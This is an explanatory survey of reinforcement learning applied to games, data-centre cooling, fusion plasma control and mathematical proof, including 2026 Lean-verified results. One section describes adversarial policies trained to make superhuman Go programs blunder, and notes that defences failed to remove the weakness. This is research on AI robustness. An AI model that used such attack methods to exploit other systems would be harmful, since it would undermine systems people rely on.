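Self-play solves the problem of reaching a first success. Even a beginner wins about half its games against a copy of itself, and its opponent improves as it does. If it played only against a world champion, it would lose every game and learn nothing. Single-player games provide no such matched opponent, and in one of them, *Montezuma's Revenge*, early learning programs almost never reached a reward.

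In self-play, an agent can get better at beating its current opponent while forgetting how to beat earlier ones. It may then make no overall progress, like a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors, beating the previous choice each time. OpenAI's games against older versions of its agent and DeepMind's league both guard against this.

Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any continuous game between two opposing teams that can run in parallel across hundreds of thousands of copies. Little ordinary work fits that description. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, looked beyond games to "structured problems" such as protein folding, reducing energy consumption and finding new materials. These have measurable results, but no opponent supplies problems at the right level of difficulty, and checking a result may require a real experiment. Software bugs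 also don't get harder as the repair agent improves, so someone has to keep finding or generating harder ones.

### Superhuman programs that amateurish play can beat

The main criticism of the record in games is that "superhuman" programs can have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They could lead KataGo into serious blunders even though they weren't good at Go in general.

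The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and consistently beat such programs without computer help during the game. So these programs were superhuman against people playing normally, but not against an expert who knew the attack.

A likely explanation is that self-play tests a program mainly in the positions that its own style of play produces. If copies of a program never play a certain strange sequence, their value estimates for the resulting positions can be badly wrong without making them lose a game. Sophy had a similar problem with drivers who brake early. Public testing may also miss such weaknesses. OpenAI opened its Dota 2 program to the public partly to see whether people could exploit it. Only 29 of 3,193 teams won a game, but the teams had four days and no program trained to find its faults.

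Defenders of the method can reply that since another learning program found the weakness, further training with the attacker among the opponents could remove it. This is reasonable in principle, and Sony did something similar by adding slower, less predictable drivers. But Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. Go has exact rules and allows almost unlimited practice, so a defence should be easier to build there than in most real-world tasks.

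The main result stands despite the criticism, because AlphaGo Zero still plays far better than the network that learned from human games, and it learned without human examples. But training to beat copies of itself mostly improves a program's average strength, rather than its worst-case reliability. This matters more for a program that guards a bank's network, where attackers will search for blind spots, than for one that reads bug reports, where few people will try to trick it.

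## Data-centre cooling and other physical control

Outside games, a learning program loses most of what made self-play work. A cooling plant has no exact simulator and no opponent, and there is only one copy of it to practise on. It does have a clear score, which is its metered energy use. Google has used machine learning to reduce that energy use since 2014, so its data centres are a useful test of whether the approach carries over to real machinery.

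A data centre's computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Fans blow the hot air across pipes of cold water. Chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers (which shed heat by evaporation) then cool the water. Operators can change the water temperature, the pump flow and the number of machines running, and these settings interact. For example, if the cooling towers work harder, they use more power, but the chillers use less.

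### Four cooling systems

*DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes software that recommended settings to human operators. Its neural networks learned from past sensor readings to predict the data centre's *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out settings that would take the plant outside its operating limits.

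Operators found it too much work to apply the recommendations by hand, so Google let the software do it. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the networks predicted every five minutes how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software discarded any combination that had an uncertain prediction or would break a safety limit, and picked the best of the rest. The local control system then checked that choice again, and operators could go back to the old rules at any time.

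Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, controlled a different part of the cooling system, the fans and water valves on one of Google's server floors. DeepMind and Google later applied their methods at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, in partnership with Trane, which supplies building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

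| | Evans and Gao | Gamble and Gao | Lazic and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Temperatures, power, pump speeds and settings | Readings from thousands of sensors | Air temperature and pressure, water temperature, server power | 50 sensor readings |
| Actions | Recommended plant settings | Plant settings, applied automatically | Fan speed and valve opening for each air-handling unit | 12 settings, such as chiller temperature and pump flow |
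| Goal | Low predicted PUE | Low predicted energy use | Temperature and pressure on target, with little fan power and water | Low energy use by the chiller plant |
| Decision interval | Not published | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Baseline | Same site with recommendations off | Same sites before AI control | Separate controller for each unit | Trane's rule-based controller |
| Trial | One "typical day" shown | 9 months | 1 day, against 1 week of the baseline | 3 months at each site |
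| Saving | 40% of cooling energy | 12%, rising to about 30%, of energy per ton of cooling | 6% to 9% of server-floor cooling cost | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy |

### What the savings mean

Cooling accounts for a small share of an efficient data centre's energy use, so a 40% cut in cooling energy is a much smaller cut in total energy. Evans and Gao put the same saving at 15% of overhead, the energy used for anything other than computing. If a site uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, that saves 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6% of the total. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) nonetheless reported a 15% cut in "overall energy usage".

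The other savings in the table are also percentages of different totals, so it would be a mistake to rank the systems by them. Lazic and colleagues counted the fan power and water used on the server floor but left out the chillers that cool the water. Luo and colleagues counted the chiller plant, but not the fans that move air around the buildings.

Luo and colleagues ran the most careful trial. They alternated daily between their software and Trane's rules, dropped the first two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The software did less well in hot weather with heavy loads, when the equipment was close to its limits and there was less to optimise. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the saving over a whole year could be different.

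Google's 2018 result comes from a before-and-after comparison. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise in savings from 12% to about 30% to the software having more data to learn from. This is plausible, but Luo and colleagues also saw their savings grow, and they list software fixes and cooler autumn weather as other possible causes. Lazic and colleagues say they would need longer experiments to measure their saving precisely. In their trial, the existing controllers were cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cool.

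None of these trials tested the software against the best that skilled engineers could do. Lazic and colleagues' baseline was *PID controllers*, standard feedback rules that adjust a machine according to how far a reading is from its target. Each one controlled only its own unit, so some units could run at full capacity while others did little. Trane's rules were a stronger baseline than usual, because engineers had tuned them before the trial.

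There is some evidence that the software went beyond existing human practice. Google's operators learned from the 2016 system to spread the cooling load across more equipment, and the 2018 system surprised them by making colder water than usual in winter. Luo and colleagues' software learned to correct for a badly calibrated sensor. These were real discoveries of savings the operators had missed, but engineers might have found them too with enough time to study each plant.

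### How far ahead the software looked

The 2016 system is best described as prediction followed by optimisation, because it learned from past operating records and recommended the settings with the best predicted result. The 2018 system is harder to classify. Gamble and Gao never call it reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed case without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe the core of their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the 2018 system.

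Lazic and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning. Their program learned a simple linear model of how temperatures and pressures respond to the fans and valves. It then planned a sequence of settings, applied the first one, and planned again 30 seconds later. Each plan set two controls on each of many dozens of units and had about 1,200 variables in total, which implies that it covered less than ten minutes.

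Luo and colleagues' software is the clearest case of reinforcement learning. Every day, the team retrained the software's networks on all the data so far, including the results of its own decisions, and the updated networks chose the next day's settings. But the networks predicted energy use over only the next 15 minutes, or three decisions. People handled the decisions with longer consequences. The plant could not switch chillers on and off more than once every two hours, so the team wrote rules for how many to run. The order in which the chillers take turns can change only every few weeks, and the team left it out of the trial.

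These systems provide little evidence about long training horizons because they didn't need them. Most settings take effect within minutes, and the meter provides a reward at every step, whereas a software project or a scientific experiment may give no useful score until the end.

The cooling results are better evidence that a program can learn more from experimenting than from watching existing controllers. Lazic and colleagues trained one model on three hours of random changes to the controls and another on a week of records from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data. The first model ran the data-centre floor at about 6.5% lower cost by the program's own measure, although each model was in control for only about a day. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about what other settings would do.

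Luo and colleagues had the same problem. Trane's rules produced many of the same settings every time, so networks trained on data from the rules often made predictions from sensor readings alone, without using the settings. The team eventually trained only on data from the software's own decisions, even though they had about ten times as much data from the rules. They did not have time to test how much this helped.

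### Learning on a live plant

A plant that makes one decision every five minutes produces about 300 examples a day, so it would take about 7,000 years to make as many decisions as AlphaGo Zero made in its first three days of self-play. Some of the data would be out of date long before then, because sensors drift and mineral deposits make chillers less efficient until somebody cleans them. Comparing two versions of the software is also slow, since each has to run long enough to cover a range of weather and loads.

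Mistakes on a live plant can also overheat servers, damage equipment or make a building uncomfortable. Luo and colleagues' software had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. The written rules sometimes conflicted and left no permitted action, so control went back to Trane's system. At other times they were too strict and stopped the software from doing things that Trane's controller did.

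These limits also restrict exploration. The software tried a less certain option in 5% of its decisions, and only if it predicted that the option was safe. Lazic and colleagues kept their random changes within a range based on past operation, and limited the size of each change to avoid wearing out the hardware. Google gave its 2018 system a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings. Such precautions are sensible, but they make a program less likely to find an unusual strategy that works much better.

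### Training in simulation: plasma control

If a simulator is accurate enough, a program can make its mistakes there instead of on real equipment. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) describes using this approach on a *tokamak*, a ring-shaped fusion research machine that holds very hot, electrically charged gas (plasma) in place with magnetic fields. Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network entirely in simulation, then ran it without further tuning on TCV, a tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne.

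The network ran 10,000 times a second, reading magnetic sensors and setting the voltages of 19 coils. For each experiment, the researchers specified targets such as the plasma's position, shape and electrical current. A reward at every step measured how well the network met these targets, with a large penalty for breaking an operating limit. Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and usually took one to three days.

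In an initial test on the real machine, the network kept the plasma's current within 0.5% of its target on average and its boundary within about 0.75 cm. The researchers' goals were 3% and 2 cm. In other experiments it produced several unusual plasma shapes, and it kept two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

The simulator was not an exact copy of the machine, as the rules of Go are of a real game, and Degrave and colleagues dealt with the differences in several ways:

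- They added the delays and noise that they had measured in the real sensors and power supplies.
- They varied properties such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance from one episode to the next without giving the network the values, so that it had to learn to cope with the whole range.
- They ended an episode with a penalty if the plasma entered conditions that the simulator was known to model badly. The network learned to stay away from them.

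The last of these methods works only if engineers already know the conditions in which the simulator is wrong. It also rules out any good solutions in those conditions.

An episode lasted up to one second, or 10,000 decisions, about half as many as in a game of Dota 2. But the discount factor was 0.99, so the effective horizon was only 100 decisions, or 10 milliseconds. That is still a long time for the plasma, because in the most elongated shape that Degrave and colleagues tested, an uncorrected vertical displacement would grow about fourfold in a millisecond. Like the cooling systems, though, the network had frequent rewards and did not have to learn from a distant result.

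Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have held the plasma droplets just as well, but only after a lot of engineering work. With reinforcement learning, the researchers mainly had to change the starting conditions and write a new reward. This saved expert labour, which is useful but different from exceeding what experts can achieve. They don't claim that their network controlled plasma better than any human-designed controller could.

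More recent work has extended the approach to other tokamaks, including DIII-D in the United States. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), the network that estimates future reward receives exact information about the plasma during training, which only a simulator can supply. The controller itself receives only noisy sensor readings, so it can run on the real machine.

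*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a controller on a machine run by the Chinese company ENN. In seven representative experiments, the controller was about as accurate as the existing PID controller, usually to within 1 to 5 mm, and used its control coil less. The team also added a simple correction for persistent errors caused by differences between the simulator and the machine. In a recent series of 251 experiments on this machine, 95 ended with a sudden loss of the plasma, and loss of vertical control caused 77% of those failures.

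Cooling researchers have had more trouble with simulation. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), simulations with simplified loads overstate performance, and at least one learned controller got worse in real use as conditions changed. Still, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14% to 21% from a controller deployed in 2025 that learned from stored operating data. Using stored data avoids the need for a simulator. This is a considerable advantage in cooling because every data centre has a different layout and would need its own simulator, whereas the TCV researchers could reuse one for many plasma shapes.

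## Language models trained on answers found by search

Training a program on mathematics and programming problems avoids many of the difficulties of training one on a live cooling plant. A computer can often check an answer within seconds, a wrong answer damages nothing, and a developer can run thousands of attempts at once.

### Expert iteration

The simplest way to turn checkable answers into training data is *expert iteration*:

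1. Sample several attempts at each problem from the current model.
2. Run a verifier on the attempts and keep those that pass.
3. Train the model to reproduce the ones that passed, as if a person had written them.
4. Go back to the first step with the improved model.

The search can be as simple as repeated sampling. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so the successful attempts it learns from are much better than its typical output. AlphaGo Zero's training applies the same principle with tree search. Golubev and colleagues ran one round of expert iteration when they trained their repair agent to copy its own successful attempts.

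If training on a correct answer found by search worked perfectly, the model would solve that problem every time. This has little use in itself, because the developer already has the answer. Training is more useful when it also helps the model solve other problems that it couldn't solve before, because the next round of search can then produce new training examples.

In *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), OpenAI used this method to train a model that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The researchers collected problem statements of varying difficulty, without proofs. At first the model could prove only a few of them. After eight rounds of searching and retraining, it solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style problems, compared with 29.3% for the best earlier system.

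Expert iteration throws away failed attempts, so the model gets no direct signal about what to avoid. If the verifier checks only the final answer, the model also learns faulty reasoning that happened to end in a correct answer. Lean avoids this problem because it rejects any proof with a faulty step.

### WebGPT and its demonstrators

WebGPT, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2021, was an early language model that did better than its human demonstrators. It was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. It could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations before writing an answer with references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

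The researchers first trained the model on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. People then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used about 21,500 of these comparisons to train a reward model. They tried reinforcement learning against that reward model. They also tried sampling 64 answers to each question, without training the model further, and submitting the one the reward model scored highest.

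Raters preferred the reinforcement-learning model to the one trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time. The best-of-64 method did better, at 68%, and adding reinforcement learning to it helped little. Raters also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time.

WebGPT modestly outperformed its human demonstrators, mainly by generating several answers to each question at the time of use and selecting among them. Its reward was a prediction of human judgement, and it had to provide quotations partly because raters would otherwise have found it hard to tell whether an answer was accurate. The result is evidence that a model can write better answers than its demonstrators, but not that it can write answers too good for people to judge.

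### DeepSeek-R1 and the group-relative update

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used mainly checkable answers to train DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It released the model in January 2025 and published a paper about it in *Nature* that September.

DeepSeek used a method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each problem, the model produces a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of attempt $i$ is the same one that Golubev and colleagues used for their repair agent:

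$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose that two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training then adjusts the parameters to increase

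$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The clip function limits this ratio to a range around 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a correct attempt has become 30% more probable, its term stays at $1.2 \times 1.73 \approx 2.08$, so raising its probability further brings no gain. The last term penalizes moving away from a reference model, with strength $\beta$.

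PPO normally needs a value function, which for a language model is often a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO instead uses the average reward from a group of attempts at the same problem, which saves a lot of memory and computation. However, every step in an attempt then gets the same advantage.

GRPO also gives more weight than expert iteration to rare successes on hard problems. Suppose the model solves an easy problem in seven of eight attempts and a hard one in one of eight. Expert iteration would train on seven solutions to the easy problem and one to the hard one. GRPO would give each easy solution an advantage of 0.38 and the single hard solution an advantage of 2.65, so the correct solutions to each problem would have a total advantage of about 2.65. GRPO also uses the failed attempts in the update.

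DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, with no intermediate training on demonstrations of reasoning. It computed the rewards with simple rules that checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran tests on a program. A second, equally weighted reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and answer in the right format.

DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it learned to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek did not reward length.

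DeepSeek's result is good evidence for outcome rewards because it comes from comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence that this training can take a model past the best humans, because DeepSeek compared the model with the average AIME contestant, and the best contestants score much higher. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics written by people, and DeepSeek acknowledged that its web data included answers written by other AI models.

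R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For the final DeepSeek-R1, the company started with a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It then sampled new solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones. It retrained the base model on these and 200,000 examples of other tasks, then applied reinforcement learning again. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely better than R1-Zero, so the demonstrations seem to have improved the model's writing more than its mathematics.

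DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search used in Go, with little success. A language model has far more possible continuations at each step than a chess program has moves, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a value function good enough to guide the search.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind got tree search to work for mathematics by having its program AlphaProof write proofs in Lean. A Lean proof is a sequence of short commands called *tactics*. After each one, Lean either rejects it or reports what remains to be proved. Like the rules of Go for AlphaGo Zero, Lean determines exactly where each move leads and when the program has succeeded.

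Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described AlphaProof in *Nature* in November 2025. Its network proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps a proof will need, and a search based on AlphaZero's uses both. The network first learned from existing mathematics and Lean proofs, but further training required far more problems than people had written in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still learn from them by trying to prove or disprove each one.

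For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also trained at test time. It generated many variations on the target problem, trained on them with reinforcement learning, and used what it learned to attempt the original. This makes training and search harder to distinguish, because the program updates its parameters to solve a single problem.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal and lower than 58 of the contestants. DeepMind had shown that the method could match very good young mathematicians, but experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each solution, whereas contestants have four and a half hours for three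 problems.

A year later, an OpenAI language model scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The model worked within the contestants' time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or other tools. Former medallists graded the proofs.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2021, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of grade-school mathematics, while children aged nine to 12 scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Five years later, AI systems were producing proofs that no mathematician had found.

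These proofs are difficult to grade if they are written only in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's February attempts at ten research-level problems, for which "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, and that one it had been confident about turned out wrong.

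Lean makes the grading much more reliable. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step against basic logical axioms, and other people have written separate versions of it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists what still needs checking. Software can detect whether a file adds extra axioms or leaves a gap marked "sorry", but a person has to read the theorem in Lean and confirm that it matches the original problem.

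| | Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in 2026 | 8 September | 6 October | 20 November |
| Human guidance | Staff redirected agents and shared findings between groups | Mostly one prompt per problem | A mathematician worked with Claude for about six weeks |
| Lean proof | Yes | For some results | Yes |
| Who reported the Lean check | OpenAI | OpenAI | Lean and Mathlib communities, and outside mathematicians |

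The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven "Millennium Prize Problems", one of which is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, in which a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force speeds up without limit in a finite time.

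A group of about 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model and working at the same time, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, spent 17 more hours writing and verifying the Lean version. Staff gave the agents other agents' solution to a related problem, and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned little from it. Human researchers were also getting close to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a related problem after nearly a year of work that relied heavily on AI tools.

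*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes a dispute over whether that work helped OpenAI's model. Buckmaster had put the project's drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work and that the proofs differ significantly, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models. If that data did help, the model had some expert demonstrations to learn from.

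OpenAI next published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs.

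Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports formal proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, while Techno-Science reports them for about 42% of the main results. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs over time, which may explain the difference.

Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that OpenAI consulted its independent advisory group about how to publish its mathematical results, and that this did not amount to approving the proofs. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the group confirmed the results, which appears to be a mistake. The group had asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

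Lean also cannot establish whether a proof is original. OpenAI had earlier published ten results from an internal version of Astra, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the model formalised each argument in Lean. But Scientific American reports that one of the results, about packing spheres in many dimensions, depends on an uncredited argument from a 2016 paper. The result still improved on the best previously known one, but it partly recombined human work.

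The Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge announced a proof that he had developed with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he directed the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he does not yet understand all of the proof.

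This result has had the most thorough outside check. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof a day after the announcement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an exported copy to guard against malicious code in the original files.

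unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the theorem exactly matches the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, separately confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, as Techno-Science reports. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for what mathematicians call Dirichlet L-functions.

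The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay is not evidence of a flaw in the proof. So many separate checks are very unlikely to have all missed the same error.

### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

Checking a proof in Lean is close to an ideal outcome reward. The check is exact and covers every step, and the person who runs it doesn't need to understand the argument. The Riemann proof shows that an AI system can help produce a correct result that is too long for anyone to read, which strongly supports the idea that a verifier can judge results that people can't.

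A formal check establishes that a theorem is true, whatever method found the proof, so it does not show that reinforcement learning produced the result. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) points out that proofs can give reinforcement learning a clear pass or fail, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement does not mention reinforcement learning. In it, OpenAI says it had been training the model since 28 August and switched the agents to a further-trained version during the work, but does not say what the training consisted of. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how much of its result came from reinforcement learning, from a larger or better base model, or from search at the time of use.

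Alexander Wei, who led the work on OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model, credited advances in both "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling", which means using more computing while the model works on a problem. He did not say how much each contributed. Reinforcement learning probably also played a large part in the 2026 results, since DeepSeek and DeepMind have both published evidence that it works well for mathematics.

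Search played a large part in the Navier–Stokes proof. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, which would cost around $6.5 million at the public price for GPT-6 Astra that Willison uses. The October results needed much less computing. OpenAI says each took about three hours on average on ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful public service. But that average covers only the problems the model solved. If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, the total would be about 32 hours for each of the 372 families.

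OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, and outsiders can't run the model. Sutherland told Scientific American that until they can, people should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem from a single prompt as unverified.

A fairer test would give the model the same problems and the same amount of computing before and after reinforcement learning, and publish every failure. WebGPT's researchers ran a smaller version of this comparison in 2021, and search did better. DeepSeek's test of R1-Zero found a very large gain from reinforcement learning, but on problems many people can solve.

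Even a clear win for reinforcement learning in such a test would not show how long the training episodes had been. OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI has not said whether the model ever trained on anything nearly as long. It might have trained on much shorter problems and managed the longer job with the help of thousands of agents and some human coordination.

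## Finding a first success, and what the base model supplies

DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems before reinforcement learning began, so the training had correct answers to reinforce from the start. On a longer task, a model may fail every attempt. Under GRPO, it then learns nothing from that problem, even though the failed attempts use as much computing as successful ones.

Some training methods score a failure as −1 without comparing it with the rest of its group, so failed attempts do change the policy. But this only makes those particular attempts less likely and gives no direct information about which of the many alternatives would work.

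### Why long tasks rarely succeed by chance

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and it gets each one right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task in $0.8^{20} \approx 1.2\%$ of attempts, and only about 9% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts.

The same arithmetic makes progress fast once training gets going. Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% raises the success rate for the whole task from 1.2% to 12%. The early successes that make such improvements possible are hard to get.

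The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent that notices its mistakes can go back and fix them, which makes success more likely, but an early misunderstanding can ruin everything that follows.

### Montezuma's Revenge

OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) describes this problem in an Atari game. To reach the first key, the player has to go down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. A program that starts by acting at random has to do all of this by luck. If it had a one-in-ten chance of completing each of the five stages, it would reach the key about once in 100,000 tries.

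OpenAI recorded one person's game and used it to choose where the agent started. At first the agent began a single jump away from the key. Once it matched or beat the person's score on the rest of the game in at least 20% of attempts, the training program moved the starting point slightly earlier. Eventually the agent played the whole game without the recording.

At each stage, the agent had to learn only a short new stretch, because it could already play most of what came after. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than exponentially. In the 20-step example with 50% accuracy per step, an agent that had mastered the later steps would need about two attempts to get past a new one, instead of about a million to get through all 20.

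The agent scored 74,500, higher than any previously published result. It was trained to maximise its score rather than to copy the person, so it could find better moves. But the recording had removed most of the need for exploration, which OpenAI concluded was the harder part of the problem.

This method requires a task that developers can restart from any point. They can do that with a copy of a software project, but not with a live cooling plant. The results were also fragile. Some training runs failed, and OpenAI couldn't find settings that worked for two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. When the researchers made the trained agent repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000.

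### How a base model changes the odds

An untrained language model would have a much harder exploration problem than an Atari agent. If it chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ attempts. Pre-training makes success far more likely. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, solved 9.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems on the first attempt, before any reinforcement learning.

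In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the base model's prior knowledge a "double-edged sword". It lets the model find some correct answers, but it also determines which answers the model tries. Attempts that look very different from the base model's usual output are mostly nonsense, so training penalises them and reinforces familiar approaches. Yue and colleagues therefore suspect that reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more likely to do what the base model could already do.

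DeepSeek-R1's gains don't show whether training taught the model something new or just made it use its existing abilities more reliably, because either could raise its accuracy on a single attempt.

### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

Researchers try to separate these two explanations with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

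$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@128 of $1-0.99^{128} \approx 72\%$. Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 measures the model's reliability, and pass@k for a large $k$ measures the share of problems it can solve at least once in $k$ attempts.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and after training it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

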